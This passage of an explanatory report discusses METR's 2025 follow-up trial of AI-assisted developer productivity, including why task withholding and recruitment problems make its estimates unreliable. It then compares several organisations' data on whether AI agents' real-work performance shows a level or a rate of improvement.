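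METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted over 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the results unreliable evidence of how much AI was helping.

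By then, the developers who expected the most from AI did not want to take part. More of them were refusing to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

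Randomisation gives a fair comparison only for the tasks in the trial, so the result can differ greatly from the effect on all of a developer's work. Suppose a developer has two kinds of task that take the same total time by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on one kind and by 60% on the other. AI saves 32.5% over all the work, but if the developer submits only the first kind, the trial shows a saving of 5%.

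Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. METR thinks the published estimates are probably a lower limit on the benefit, and that developers in early 2026 gained more from AI than those in early 2025. It considers its data only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

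Better designs have drawbacks too. METR could pay more for shorter, stricter trials. It could also set the tasks itself, but then developers would not be doing their normal work, which was the main advantage of the original trial. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit people who rely on AI. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them, so AI's benefit will become harder to measure directly.

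### Level and rate

The evidence shows much more clearly how well agents do real work than how fast they are improving at it. In every kind of expert grading, agents did worse than their scores would suggest. Measuring the rate of improvement requires comparable results from at least two dates, which most of these studies lack.

| Data | Period compared | What it shows about pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March to October 2026 | A rate, but changes in delegation may bias it either way |
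| Anthropic's share of work led by Claude | February to August 2026 | A steep rise in use, not a rate of ability |
| METR's maintainer reviews | Models from June 2024 to September 2025 | Weak evidence of a slower rise in percentage points |
| Epoch's work tasks | October and November 2026 | A level only |
| METR's judgement tasks | About a year apart | A direction, but no rate |
| METR's developer trials | Early and late 2025 | Probably a direction, but no reliable rate |

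OpenAI's records therefore provide the only usable estimate of pace. They suggest that performance in real work can lag far behind benchmarks and still improve about as quickly. In October, the 50% horizon for delegated tasks was roughly 2.2 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks was about 40 hours, 18 times as long. METR had measured a horizon of about 2 hours for o3, which came out in April 2025. By this comparison, unaided agents at OpenAI were about 18 months behind the benchmark, although some of that lag may come from different ways of estimating how long tasks take people.

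OpenAI's data don't settle whether the delay is growing, because they are consistent with a doubling time for delegated work of either five months or 3.6 months, the same as METR's. The ratio between the two horizons would grow about 1.9-fold every year if the doubling time were five months, and stay the same if it were 3.6. OpenAI could learn more by giving a sample of October's tasks to the agents its researchers were using in March, because the mix of work would then be the same for both.
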